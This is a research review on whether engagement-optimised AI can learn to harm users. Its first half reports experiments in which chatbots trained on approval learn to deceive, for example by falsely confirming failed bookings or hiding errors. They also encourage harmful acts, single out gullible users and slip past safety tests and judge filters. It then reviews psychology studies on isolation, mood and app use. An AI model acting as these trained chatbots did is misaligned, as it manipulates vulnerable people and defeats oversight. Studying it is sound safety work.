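| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
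| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the chatbot responded to a sample of them, and a model playing the user rated each response from 1 to 10. The best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths of the conversations stood in for those that real users would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, then made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

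The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. At the start it gave almost no harmful replies, apart from some in action-advice. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards considers taking medicines from work and selling them to buy more cards. The trained chatbot praises the plan as clever and tells her it amounts to borrowing. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

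The reward in all four environments was approval. The chatbot wasn't rewarded for keeping people talking or bringing them back, so the experiment provides direct evidence about optimising for thumbs-up ratings but only indirect evidence about optimising for time spent. The harmful behaviour also emerged in very short conversations. A therapy-talk conversation consisted of one message and one reply, and the other environments had at most two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbots didn't become much more harmful. They attribute this to weaknesses in their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That prediction is untested, so their results provide little evidence about strategies that work over weeks.

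Action-advice comes closest to a system that benefits from changing a user's life. The chatbot's advice affects whether the user does something harmful, such as trying smoking, and that experience affects how the user then rates the chatbot. The chatbot learned to make the harmful choice more likely because users who made it gave higher ratings. But Williams and colleagues had set up the simulation so that people who took the harmful action enjoyed it, which they admit is unrealistic. Social isolation was one of the twelve topics in therapy-talk, alongside drinking, theft and overspending, but they don't discuss it separately. Even there, the chatbot would have been rewarded for endorsing a user's wish to withdraw, but not for any extra use that followed.

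### Singling out the vulnerable

Not everyone wants a therapist to approve of their worst impulses, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" users, who rated encouragement highly, and others, who preferred a chatbot that challenged them. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user, as a product with a memory function might. Notes on gameable users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and notes on the others contained hints that they made their own decisions.

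Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else sensible advice. It gave opposite answers to two versions of the same user, a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and asked whether to take some to stay awake at work. The two versions differed only in the character traits listed in the notes about them.

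An invented example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that gameable users rate encouragement at 9 and caution at 4, while everyone else rates encouragement at 2 and caution at 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Caution everyone | 7.92 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 8.02 |

A chatbot that had to treat all users alike would score best by being cautious. If it can tell users apart, it can score slightly higher by harming a few of them, because this doesn't lower its score with the rest. The average score rises by only a tenth of a point, so a company monitoring the average would see nothing unusual.

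The chatbot also learned to target users when the notes described no weakness. In another version, the only difference between the groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned even faster to target the people who liked red. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have prompted the original model to take extra care. In a further version, the opening situations were identical and the chatbot had to work out each user's type from the conversation. It made many more mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, but so were about 20% of those with the others. These tests used evenly mixed groups or didn't vary the mix, so they don't show how accurately the chatbot would target vulnerable users without notes when such users are rare.

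### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues expected two common precautions to prevent most of this. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training, but harmful behaviour in therapy-talk fell only a little, even when these examples made up to 75% of the data.

The researchers ran two published tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Training on user approval often left the scores unchanged, and when 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. The safety examples improved the chatbots' results, but some chatbots that looked better than before continued to harm gameable users. Tests made up of ordinary questions contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful replies, so they can miss even severe behaviour.

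The second precaution was to use another model, GPT-4o-mini, to check each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one with a longer list of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that remained.

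With the filter, the chatbot in booking-assistance stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users who didn't book never found out that the tool had failed, and their ratings stayed high. The researchers had told the judge that the user couldn't see error messages and that hiding them counted as deception, but the judge still let many of these conversations through. Customers may never notice this kind of nudge, though they would discover a false confirmation when they turned up at the airport.

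The researchers also asked a chatbot trained on therapy-talk to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In a few cases it gave other reasons, such as keeping the user coming back to therapy or building a dependent relationship. These reasons resemble an engagement strategy, but the training hadn't rewarded return visits, and the instructions told the chatbot to keep looking for deeper motives. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

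### Rewarding engagement directly

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging. Unlike the other experiments, this one involved real users and used engagement itself as the reward.

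The researchers started with GPT-J, an open language model that they had adapted to fiction because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. They trained a second, smaller model to score replies, using about 50 million partial conversations from the app's records, each marked with what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. Other versions used whether the user asked for a different reply, or how many stars the user gave the reply. When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted several replies (four in one set of tests), and the app sent the one with the highest score.

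The company then ran A/B tests against the same chatbot without scoring. Each test normally measured the length of conversations over twelve hours. If a scoring model beat the previous best, the company ran a second test, following at least 10,000 new users in each group for 30 days to see how many came back. The best system lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. As the company increased the training set from 62,000 examples to 24 million, the gain in conversation length grew to about 50% for the smallest scoring model.

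The scoring model is based only on the next few messages, but the company chooses between scoring models by testing whether people are still using the app a month later. If a scoring model happened to give higher scores to replies that made people dependent, that dependence would improve its test results.

The results don't show that this happened. Irvine and colleagues define four measures of engagement: conversation length, retention, requests for a new reply and star ratings. They assume that people who talk longer are enjoying themselves, but conversation length and retention could rise either because characters are funnier or because their replies make it awkward to say goodbye. The system also had little room to invent new tactics, because it only chose among replies that the chatbot was already likely to write. Irvine and colleagues describe retraining the chatbot itself as a later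 step.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. They think Chai's training could explain the replies in one case. This is a reason to investigate, but it can't establish a cause. Few companies disclose what they optimise, so there is little to compare these platforms with.

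El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded a narrower kind of engagement, which they defined as simulated readers preferring one social media post to another. They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had each write pairs of posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different biographies, who chose between the posts. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to write more like the posts that most readers preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the readers had thought of each post. GPT-4o then checked new posts for disinformation and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour:

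| Model | Share of contests won against the original | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, original | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

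In their summary, El and Zou highlight a 188.6% rise in disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media. Those figures are for Qwen trained with text feedback, and the rise amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose in all four trained versions, but by less than half a percentage point each time. El and Zou also trained the models to write sales pitches and election messages, and every measure of misbehaviour rose in both tasks. Competing for an audience therefore made the models misbehave somewhat more in most cases, even though they were instructed to stay truthful, but the result for social media depended on the model.

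The readers in this experiment only chose between two posts, so a strategy that worked by changing readers over time couldn't have gained anything.

### Do simulations find only what researchers put in?

Sceptics can fairly object that in several of these studies, researchers gave simulated users a weakness and then reported that an algorithm had discovered it. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising rule themselves. In the overspending conversations, Williams and colleagues told the model playing a gameable user that this person "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". Such results can't show how many real people have the weakness or how strong it is.

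The objection has less force against findings about what happens once a weakness exists. An algorithm might fail to find the weakness, as the attempts at ten-step training suggest. Llama-3 had been trained to avoid the replies that earned the highest ratings, but the algorithm reached them anyway through random variation in what the model wrote. The failures of the safety examples and the judge surprised the researchers, who had not written them into the simulation. Given the result for 2% of users, the argument needs to assume only that a few people approve of advice that harms them and that something in their messages or records distinguishes them from other users.

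Some evidence doesn't rely on users designed to have a weakness. El and Zou didn't tell their simulated readers to prefer false posts, but the readers' preferences came from GPT-4o-mini and may not match human ones. El and Zou checked this with people only for sales pitches, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Williams and colleagues cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing raters that wrong answers are right. That study used factual and coding questions, where much less is at stake than in therapy.

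None of these experiments has shown a system learning to lower people's mood or increase their isolation in order to raise use. The recommender experiments simulated opinions and preferences, Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, and El and Zou rewarded single choices. Chai rewarded use by real people but did not report their mood or social contact.

Someone could build the missing simulation in an afternoon. It would need users whose mood carries over from one day to the next and a recommender rewarded for minutes of use over several weeks. As in the two-mood example, the result would depend on whether the programmer made unhappy users spend more or less time on the app. Choosing between those rules requires evidence about how isolation and low mood affect real people's behaviour.

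## Laboratory experiments on isolation and low mood

In the two-mood example, an app can gain from making a user unhappy only if g, the extra time the user spends on it in a low mood, is large enough. Psychologists have two conflicting accounts of how isolated or unhappy people behave, and only one implies that g is positive.

People sometimes go online to make up for something missing from their offline lives. Kardefelt-Winther called this "compensatory internet use" in *A conceptual and methodological critique of internet addiction research* (2013). He complained that researchers often mentioned the idea but rarely investigated it. *Does the Type of Smartphone Usage Behavior Influence Problematic Smartphone Use* gives the example of someone who lacks social contact and looks for it on social media. The app meets the need, but not as well as company would, so the person may come to depend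 on it.

On the withdrawal account, low mood dulls people's interest in everything, including their phones. This loss of interest or pleasure is called anhedonia, and it is a common symptom of depression. *Daily Social Isolation Maps Onto Distinctive Features of Anhedonic Behavior* (Gigli, Castellano and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which long isolation made rodents consume less sugar and lose some of their preference for it. If people respond to apps in the same way, g is zero or negative.

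Both accounts could be true, even of the same person. *Positive Emotion Regulation in Addiction*, a review, describes people with addictions as taking drugs to blunt distress while getting less enjoyment from ordinary rewards. If something similar happens with phones, low mood might reduce the appeal of a walk or a dinner with friends more than it reduces the appeal of scrolling. The person would then scroll more, even though they enjoyed it less than before.

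Self-reports favour the idea that people go online to compensate for unhappiness. In *Diagnostic Criteria for Problematic Internet Use among U.S. University Students*, 63% of focus group participants said they had gone online to escape problems or relieve a bad mood. But people also go online when they are happy, so we can't tell from this whether unhappiness increases their total use. An experiment could test this by making some people feel lonely or sad and comparing what they do next with what others do.

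### Four hours alone

Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, studied 40 people aged 16 to 19. They excluded anyone who lived alone, was very lonely or had few friends, to see how a brief loss of social contact affects sociable adolescents.

Each participant came to three sessions. The first was a baseline with no isolation. In each of the other two, the participant spent three and a half to four hours alone in a room. In one, they handed over their phones and laptops and passed the time with books, puzzles or their own hobbies. In the other, they could use any device as much as they liked, and on average they spent 47% of the session socialising online, mostly by messaging friends.

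The table shows how participants' feelings changed over the first three hours, measured by Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Feeling | Alone without devices | Alone with devices |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Up 1.04 | Up 0.63 |
| Boredom | Up 1.45 | Up 0.65 |
| Positive mood | Down 0.74 | Down 0.74 |
| Negative mood | No clear change | No clear change |
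| Craving for company | No clear change | No clear change |

On a scale from 0 to 100, loneliness rose about four points an hour more slowly when participants had their devices. This supports one part of the compensation account, that going online relieves loneliness. However, participants' positive mood fell just as far with their devices as without them. The procedure made people lonely and bored but not sad, so it can't show how sadness affects behaviour.

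After each session, participants did two tasks for small amounts of money. In one, they received 48 offers of 1 or 4 points for pressing a button rapidly for ten seconds. Hard offers required 80% of the participant's maximum number of presses, and easy ones 40%. When participants succeeded, they also saw pictures of people enjoying each other's company or of landscapes.

Tomova and colleagues planned to analyse how many offers people accepted and how quickly they decided. But some participants accepted every offer, so the counts varied too little to analyse. The researchers therefore used speed as the main measure, reasoning that a quick decision indicates a strong preference.

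After isolation without devices, participants decided in roughly a quarter less time than at baseline (a difference of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale) and roughly 15% less time than after isolation with devices (a difference of 0.16). The difference between the two isolation sessions was clearest when the offer combined a high reward with social pictures. After isolation with devices, participants' speed didn't differ significantly from baseline.

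Loneliness seems to explain the result better than boredom. The more a participant's loneliness differed between the two isolation sessions, the more their speed differed on hard, well-paid offers with social pictures (a correlation of −0.45). Tomova and colleagues found no such relationship for offers with landscapes, and none for boredom or mood. However, this was an exploratory analysis of 40 people.

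In the other task, participants chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The machines swapped roles every seven turns. Isolation didn't change how often participants chose the better machine. After isolation without devices, they wrongly stuck with the previously better machine less often following the first swap, but not following the next two. In a statistical model, they appeared to give more weight to each new result, although the evidence for this was only moderate for wins. The paper's evidence for better reward learning is therefore weaker than its evidence for speed.

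Because the baseline always came first, practice could have made people faster in the later sessions. Tomova and colleagues checked for order effects and found none. The comparison between the two isolation sessions largely avoids this problem because about half the participants did each one first. But the devices offered entertainment as well as company, and teenagers who have just spent four hours without a phone may be keen on any stimulation.

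### Why quick decisions are not compulsive use

Compulsive use involves a struggle for control, and participants in this experiment had no reason to resist the offers. Accepting one took ten seconds of button-pressing and earned a few pence, so a quick "yes" was sensible. A test of compulsion would need participants who were trying to resist a reward that made them give up something they cared about, such as sleep.

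Isolation had no obvious effect on participants' choices. They accepted every offer in ten of the baseline sessions, nine of the sessions without devices and nine of the sessions with them. An engagement metric would record choices like these and the minutes of use that follow, but it would barely rise if someone opened an app a fraction of a second sooner.

The experiment also did not test whether isolation makes people use their phones more. Participants spent nearly half of one session socialising online, but they were alone in a room with little else to do, and the experiment had no comparison group with both devices and company.

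### Time alone in daily life

Gigli and colleagues studied isolation in everyday life among healthy Italians aged 20 to 30 during the restrictions of 2021. Participants first did a laboratory task in which they told two similar stimuli apart and earned rewards more often for identifying one of them. People usually develop a bias towards the answer that is rewarded more often, and the main measure of participants' response to reward was how much this bias grew. Then, over four days, they answered six short surveys a day about their social contact. The final analysis covered 106 people.

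Time spent with others had no significant relationship with the growth of the bias. Gigli and colleagues also fitted a model that separated each person's sensitivity to a reward from the influence of that reward on later choices. People who spent less time with others were more sensitive to rewards, which fits the compensation account, but rewards influenced their later choices less, which fits the withdrawal account better. The effects were modest. The full model, which also included loneliness and how pleasant people found their social contact, explained 8% of the variation in sensitivity and 5% of the variation in influence on later choices.

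Gigli and colleagues speculate that people become more sensitive to rewards at first, as a way of coping, while their learning deteriorates as isolation continues. Alternatively, the two components may partly reflect a single difference between people, since they had a strong negative correlation (−0.59). Participants also did the reward task before the four days of surveys, so the isolation recorded in the surveys can't have caused their task results, although it may resemble their lives in the preceding weeks.

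Neither account easily explains the contrast with the adolescents. Isolation went with greater weight on recent results in the adolescent experiment, but with less in the Italian study. Feeling lonely went with faster decisions among the adolescents, but loneliness scores had no significant relationship with either component among the Italians. The studies differed in their participants, tasks and length of isolation, any of which could explain the different results.

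### Isolated rats

Researchers can isolate animals for much longer than they can isolate people. In *Social isolation enhances cued-reinstatement of sucrose and nicotine seeking*, Mastrogiovanni, Wheeler and Clemens (2021) kept adult male rats alone or in groups of four for 20 days, then trained them to poke their noses into a hole. Each poke earned a sugar pellet or a dose of nicotine and turned on a light. They then withheld both the reward and the light until the rats mostly stopped poking.

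When the light came back without any reward, the isolated rats generally resumed poking more than the others. This effect was consistent in the sugar experiments. In the first nicotine experiment it depended on an earlier test each rat had taken, but it was clearer in the second.

The isolated rats ate no more sugar than the other rats when it was freely available, and they worked no harder for it when the researchers raised the number of pokes required for each pellet. An injection of nicotine restarted poking about equally in both groups. Isolation seems to have strengthened the rats' response to the signal rather than their appetite for the reward. If people are similar, isolation might make them respond to more notifications without wanting more of what the app contains, but these experiments can't test that analogy.

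Mastrogiovanni and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect by returning some of the isolated rats to shared cages after training. These rats responded less to the light than rats that stayed alone. The paper's title calls this a reversal, but the results show only a partial one. Other rats had learned the task in groups and then spent four to six days alone before the test. Isolation didn't increase their response, perhaps because it was too short or because what they had learned in company mattered more. Most groups in these comparisons had only about eight rats.

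Isolation was also stressful: after 20 days the isolated rats had about twice as much corticosterone, a stress hormone, in their blood as the others. Stress may therefore explain part of the effect, and a person who lives alone contentedly may not respond the same way. These results and those from the rodents that lost interest in sugar don't settle whether the response is compensation or withdrawal.

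### Sadness and craving

Mood is easier to change than social contact, because a short film can do it. In *Sadness, but not all negative emotions, heightens addictive substance use*, Dorison, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether sadness affects substance use differently from other unpleasant feelings. They reasoned that sadness usually follows a loss, so it directs people towards rewards that might replace what they have lost. This is close to the compensation account, but it applies to sadness rather than to low mood in general.

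Researchers randomly assigned 425 smokers to three groups. One group watched a scene from the film *Up* in which a man loses his wife, and then wrote about a loss of their own. Another watched a man use a filthy toilet in *Trainspotting* and wrote about an unsanitary experience. The third watched a clip about making furniture and wrote about their workplace. Sadness increased craving for a cigarette compared with the neutral film (d = 0.29). Disgust didn't, and if anything reduced it. The effect of sadness was modest. If one smoker were picked at random from the sadness group and one from the neutral group, the one from the sadness group would report the stronger craving about 58% of the time.

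In another experiment and its replication, 760 smokers chose between hypothetical rewards such as two puffs now or five in 20 minutes. Sad smokers were slightly more impatient (d = 0.17, both samples combined). On average they wanted 8.1% more puffs for each minute of waiting, compared with 6.9% in the neutral group.

The final experiment came closest to measuring consumption. Dorison and colleagues recruited smokers who had gone without cigarettes, confirmed their abstinence with a biochemical test, and recorded how they smoked afterwards. Those in the sad group took longer puffs and inhaled more smoke. Sad people's tendency to focus on themselves explained more of their impatience for cigarettes than how unpleasant they felt.

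These are the strongest results in favour of compensation, because the researchers controlled who became sad and measured what people consumed. But the participants were already smokers, and nicotine acts directly on the brain. In a separate survey that followed Americans for two decades, sadness predicted relapse among former smokers 10 and 20 years later, but not whether people who had never smoked would start. If the same holds for apps, sadness may increase use mainly among people who already have a strong habit.

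The difference between sadness and disgust also matters for the two-mood example, which treated low mood as a single state. People might use an app more when they are sad and less when they are disgusted, so a feed full of upsetting posts could either increase or decrease use.

Related work on social media itself includes *Attentional Bias Is Associated with Negative Emotions in Problematic Users*, which links negative emotions to the attention that people with problematic use give to social media cues. The study used the dot-probe task, which infers attention from how quickly people respond to a dot that appears near one image or another. Like the speed of accepting an offer, this does not directly measure hours of use.

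### Negative web pages

Low mood could also change what people look at online. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) asked participants to browse the web and submit their histories, then scored the text of each page for negativity using a dictionary of emotionally rated words. People who visited more negative pages had somewhat worse mental health in both samples (287 and 447 people), with correlations of about 0.13 and 0.14.

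To test what causes what, Kelly and Sharot ran an experiment with 102 people. Some read two very negative pages and the others read two neutral ones, all taken from pages that earlier participants had visited. The negative pages lowered people's mood, and which pages people read accounted for about 15% of the variation in mood not explained by other factors. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and those who had read the negative pages visited more negative pages than the others did (d = 0.44).

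Kelly and Sharot conclude that reading negative pages worsens mood and that worse mood leads people to more negative pages. The evidence for the first claim is good. The second is less certain because the groups differed in what they had just read as well as in how they felt. Someone who has read about a murder trial may look up the verdict out of curiosity, whatever their mood. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing people's mood with music or a film unrelated to anything they might look up.

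The experiment also can't show that unhappy people browse for longer, because the researchers set the length of every session. Sharot told MIT News that people with symptoms of poor mental health "are more likely to go online", but these studies didn't test that.

Even so, a change in what people look at could affect what a recommender system shows them. If unhappy people click on gloomy items more readily, even a click predictor will show them more such items, whether or not g is positive. Kelly and Sharot suggest that algorithms trained on past behaviour may strengthen the loop in this way, but they didn't test such an algorithm.

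To test a possible remedy, some participants were shown search results with labels indicating whether each page tended to make people feel better or worse. They chose fewer of the negative pages than participants who saw no labels, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). This suggests that some people choose gloomy pages without expecting them to be gloomy, so a click on such a page is poor evidence that the person wanted to feel worse.

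### From an afternoon to a year

Random assignment lets us conclude that sadness increases craving in smokers and that reading very negative pages lowers mood for at least a few minutes. It is a little less certain that isolation speeds up decisions, because that result comes from a small sample and from only one of the two measures the researchers had planned to analyse. None of these experiments measured whether isolation or sadness made people spend longer on their phones, which is what g stands for.

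Researchers could show people a sad or a neutral film, leave them in a room with phones, magazines and other people to talk to, and record what they did. With permission, they could also track phone use for the rest of the evening. The alternatives to the phone matter because isolation removes other ways of spending time. A person might use a phone for an extra hour because the evening was empty, without craving it or finding it hard to put down.

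Long-term loneliness is harder to study by experiment. The adolescents knew they would be back with their friends within hours and were paid over £100 for taking part, while someone who has been lonely for a year has no such payment and doesn't know when the loneliness will end. Tomova and colleagues note that brief and chronic loneliness can have opposite effects on social behaviour. They suggest that a lasting increase in responsiveness to reward could lead either to compulsive behaviour or to a blunted response, so we couldn't infer the sign of g after a year even from a firm result at four hours. No ethical experiment could isolate teenagers for that long. Evidence on longer periods has to come from records of people's lives, including how those with depression respond to likes, and from trials that offer chatbots to lonely users.

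An average can also hide the people at most risk. Suppose that half of an app's users spend 20 extra minutes a day on it when their mood is low, and the other half spend 20 minutes less. The average value of g is then zero, so an experiment that compared group averages would find no effect. But in the two-mood example, an app that could distinguish the two halves would gain five minutes a day from each person in the first half by keeping them in a low mood more often, and could leave everyone else alone.

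## Surveys and phone records followed over time

Researchers follow the same people for weeks or years, using repeated questionnaires, phone records, or both, to learn how lasting loneliness or depression affects people's use of apps. The researchers don't assign participants to be lonely or depressed, so they have to infer causes from the order in which things change.

The compensation account predicts that people become lonely first and then go online to relieve it. Displacement theory predicts the opposite order, with time spent on media replacing time with other people and loneliness following. Both could happen at once. The After Babel blog post *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* describes a loop in which teenagers prone to depression turn to social media and become more depressed as a result.

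If using an app lowers people's mood but low mood does not increase their use, the app may still harm them, though it gains no extra engagement from doing so.

### How a cross-lagged model works

If students who are lonely in September score high on a problematic use scale in March, that doesn't show that the loneliness came first. They probably scored high in September too, and people who score high once tend to do so again.

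A cross-lagged model allows for this by predicting each March score from both September scores:

use in March = a × use in September + b × loneliness in September

loneliness in March = c × loneliness in September + d × use in September

Here b compares lonely students with less lonely ones who started with the same use score, and d does the same for the opposite direction. Researchers usually express the scores in standard deviations. If they know the three correlations involved, they can calculate b without the original data:

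b = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / (1 − r₃²)

In this formula, r₁ is the raw correlation between loneliness in September and use in March, r₂ is the correlation between use in September and use in March, and r₃ is the correlation between loneliness in September and use in September.

If r₁ = 0.28, r₂ = 0.6 and r₃ = 0.3, then b = (0.28 − 0.18)/0.91, or about 0.11. Even if loneliness had no influence on later use, the raw correlation would be 0.18, because lonely students started with higher use and use tends to persist.

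Wu, Feng and Zhang (2024), in *The relationship between loneliness and problematic social media usage*, applied this kind of model to 538 students at four Chinese universities, surveyed three times at six-month intervals. They compared four versions of the model. In the first, each score predicted only its own later value. The second added a path from loneliness to later use, the third added one from use to later loneliness, and the fourth included both. They concluded that loneliness and problematic use each increased the other, and called the relationship causal.

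That conclusion is too strong, because something else could raise both scores. A student whose relationship ends in October may be lonelier in March and also less able to put her phone down. Imperfect questionnaires can also make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose that nobody's loneliness or problematic use changes between two surveys, that their true correlation is 0.4, and that 80% of the variation in each questionnaire's scores reflects real differences between people. The observed correlations would then be r₁ = 0.32, r₂ = 0.8 and r₃ = 0.32, and the formula would give an effect of 0.07 in both directions, although neither had any effect on the other. The September questionnaire measures problematic use imperfectly, so controlling for its score doesn't fully remove existing differences.

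### Loneliness and problematic use

The largest summary of this research comes from Fam and Männikkö (2025), in *Loneliness and Problematic Media Use*. They combined 26 longitudinal studies of 24,798 people, covering problematic use of social media, smartphones, games and the internet in general. An earlier meta-analysis had pooled raw correlations. Fam and Männikkö compared those with the results of the studies' own statistical models and with effects they calculated using the formula above:

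| Direction | Raw correlation | Studies' own models | Calculated with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness to later problematic use | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use to later loneliness | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Controlling for the earlier score removes about two thirds of the apparent effect. In one of the studies, which followed 677 Chinese schoolchildren, the correlation between loneliness and later problematic internet use was 0.22, but the effect in the cross-lagged model was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

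An effect of 0.10 is small. Among people who all start with the same score for problematic use, about 54% of the lonelier half would score above the group's average at the next survey, compared with 46% of the less lonely half. These figures assume that the other correlations are those in the September example.

The figures also suggest that any vicious circle is weak for the average person. Someone one standard deviation lonelier than others would score 0.10 standard deviations higher on problematic use at the next survey. By the survey after that, the extra problematic use would have made them lonelier by 0.10 × 0.09, or less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. The circle may be much stronger for some people, but they can't be identified from an average.

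Results varied between studies. Fam and Männikkö estimate that the effect of loneliness in a new study's model would probably fall between −0.02 and 0.23, so a well-run study could find no effect. The only study to use a scale based on psychiatric diagnostic criteria surveyed 1,258 Norwegian adolescents about problems with gaming and found an effect of 0.02.

Publication bias is another concern. If small studies that find nothing stay unpublished, the small studies in print will show larger effects than the big ones. Researchers check for this with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's result against its precision. For the path from loneliness to later use, the plot was clearly lopsided, but the less precise studies had smaller effects, the opposite of what publication bias would produce. Fam and Männikkö therefore doubt that publication bias is the cause and suggest that the studies may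 differ in other ways. The plot for the path from use to later loneliness was symmetrical.

The true effect may still be below 0.10. A few studies reported an effect as non-significant without giving its size, so the average leaves those results out. The review also covered only peer-reviewed papers in English.

The reverse effect gives displacement theory some support, but the effect of being online seems to depend on what people do there. Fam and Männikkö cite a longitudinal study in which talking to friends and family online reduced loneliness, while reading news and looking up information were unrelated to it. They also mention that Kraut and colleagues, who warned in 1998 that the internet was reducing people's social involvement, found more positive long-term effects in a follow-up a few years later.

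### Depression and later use

Studies of depression disagree more about the direction. Two of them measured problematic social media use. Raudsepp and Kais (2019), in *Longitudinal associations between problematic social media use and depressive symptoms*, surveyed Estonian schoolgirls in three successive years. *Associations Between Depression and Problematic Social Media Use* (2026) combines a daily diary kept by college students with a longer study of adolescents. Heffer, Daly and colleagues (2019), in *The longitudinal association between social media use and depressive symptoms among adolescents*, looked at social media use in general, as did Nagata and colleagues in a study of American children, reported in HealthDay's *Higher social media use tied to subsequent depressive symptoms in youth* (2025).

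| Participants | Period | Did depressive symptoms predict later use? | Did use predict later symptoms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 Estonian girls | Two years | Yes | No |
| 169 college students | Two weeks, daily | Yes | Yes |
| 473 adolescents | Nine months | Yes | No |
| 594 adolescents | Two years | Only among girls | No |
| 1,132 undergraduates | Six years | No | No |
| 11,876 American children | Three years | No | Yes |

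The result for girls in the study by Heffer and colleagues comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *Data Show No Evidence That Teens' Social Media Use Predicts Depression*.

Among the Estonian girls, those who started with more symptoms of depression had a steeper rise in problematic use (a standardised effect of 0.23). The effect in the other direction was 0.06 and not significant. But some of the paper's figures must be wrong. It reports that the girls' average score on the Bergen scale was 11.5, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and that 7.7% of them scored 19 or more, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation.

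In all three studies in the table that used problematic use scales, depressive symptoms predicted higher scores later. But a girl who becomes depressed could score higher on the Bergen scale because she now uses Instagram to forget about her problems, even if she spends no more time on it.

The American study is by far the largest, and it compared each child with the same child in other years. After a child's social media use rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms increased. Neuroscience News' *More Social Media, More Depression* reports that symptoms didn't predict more use, and that average use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day over the three years. The participants were 9 or 10 at the start, and most can't have been using social media much. A sad child without an account can't respond by scrolling more, so the study may be weak evidence about whether sadness leads sixteen-year-olds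 to use social media more. The children also estimated their own use.

If low mood increases use among teenage girls but not among adults or younger children, then g in the two-mood example depends on age and sex. The evidence for that is only suggestive, because the studies differed in many other ways.

### Phone logs and daily mood

Most of these studies relied on people's own accounts of their use. Winbush, McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone use in a large US adult population*, recorded it automatically. They installed an app on the Android phones of 10,099 American adults and logged the time spent on each category of app for up to four weeks. Each morning they asked participants how they had felt over the last day, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The median participant spent about six hours a day on the phone, 43 minutes of it on social apps.

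Mood didn't significantly predict how much time people spent on social apps the following week, whether the researchers compared people with each other or compared each person's weeks with that person's own average. The within-person effect of a worse mood was −0.005 standard deviations, where a negative number means less use. Time on social apps didn't predict the following week's mood either.

The standard deviation of social-app use was about 67 minutes a day. By a rough conversion, a one-unit worsening in mood would add less than a minute of use a day, even at the upper end of the margin of error. That is well short of the ten-minute break-even point in the two-mood example, although the numbers in that example were invented.

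For non-social apps, the within-person results pointed towards the withdrawal account. After a week of worse mood than usual, people used these apps slightly less (an effect of 0.012). After a week of heavier use than usual, their mood also tended to be better. Yet people who generally used these apps more than others did had worse moods on average.

These results can all be true together. Suppose a man who is out of work spends eight hours a day on his phone. He may be less happy than his neighbour, who spends three. But his best weeks may be the ones in which he spends ten hours a day, because he is planning a trip or messaging an old friend. Comparing him with his neighbour would suggest that phone use goes with unhappiness, while comparing his own weeks would suggest the reverse. The comparison between his own weeks is more relevant to engagement optimisation, because an app that affects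 someone's mood changes it relative to that person's own past.

The study has limits that weaken it as evidence about the most vulnerable users:

- All the participants were adults, and their average age was 44. Effects that build up over months or years wouldn't appear in four weeks.
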